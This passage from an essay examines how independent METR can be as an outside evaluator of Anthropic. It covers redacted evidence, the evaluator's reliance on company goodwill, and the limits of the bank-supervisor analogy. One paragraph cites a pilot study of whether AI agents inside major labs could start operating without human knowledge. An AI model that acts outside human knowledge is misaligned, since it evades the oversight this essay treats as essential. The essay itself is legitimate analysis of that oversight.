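Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. Competitors would value details of how a lab trains its models and where AI helps most, and publishing them could speed up the race that the July signatories wanted to be able to slow. The redactions also didn't prevent METR from publishing an unflattering conclusion.

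Still, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently, but the redactions prevent outsiders from trying. Mowshowitz particularly regretted losing the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help people judge whether the acceleration will continue. He endorsed a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

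Redactions are at least visible when METR announces them. It is harder to see how a reviewer's wish to be invited back affects what it writes. METR was unusually open about this in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge. It wrote that its work depended on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected both the design of the study and smaller decisions along the way:

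- A company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report.
- METR set "a relatively high bar" for deciding which redactions to contest.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stood by its conclusions and pointed out that the companies had no right to approve the final report, though some had held that right in the past. Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but an author who needs a company's goodwill may start to find unflattering claims harder to defend than flattering ones. The lack of comparisons between companies also made the study less useful to lab employees. An Anthropic employee who wanted to know whether Google supervised its agents more carefully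 would have learned little from it, although Kelley thought people use reference groups for this sort of comparison.

One reader of the study concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring, but it may be less true now that Amodei has staked some of his credibility on outside evaluators. Dismissing METR soon after an awkward finding would attract attention. Anthropic could more easily delay documents, redact more, or give the next assessment to someone else.

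Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that those supervisors work for the government and that banks can't opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The objection is sound, and METR had earlier tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the labs and would warn everyone if something was badly wrong. Anthropic also says that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. A team that works at Anthropic's desks, on Anthropic's equipment, only loosely meets the operational part of that standard.

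Gyges was less convincing about METR's size. In September, Gyges argued that an organisation of about 35 people could not meaningfully check or even record what Anthropic does. METR can't watch the whole company, but two months later a handful of its staff showed that an important public sentence had given the wrong impression. They caught this because they could read the private version, and for that kind of error, access mattered far more than the number of staff.

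METR has also not yet faced the hardest test of its independence. In both May and November, it agreed that the risk was low but criticised how Anthropic had argued or presented its case. Anthropic could address that criticism by rewriting a few pages. If METR ever concludes that a model is too dangerous to release or to keep training, Anthropic would have much more to lose by letting METR publish that conclusion, and METR's staff would have to say this about the work of people they know.
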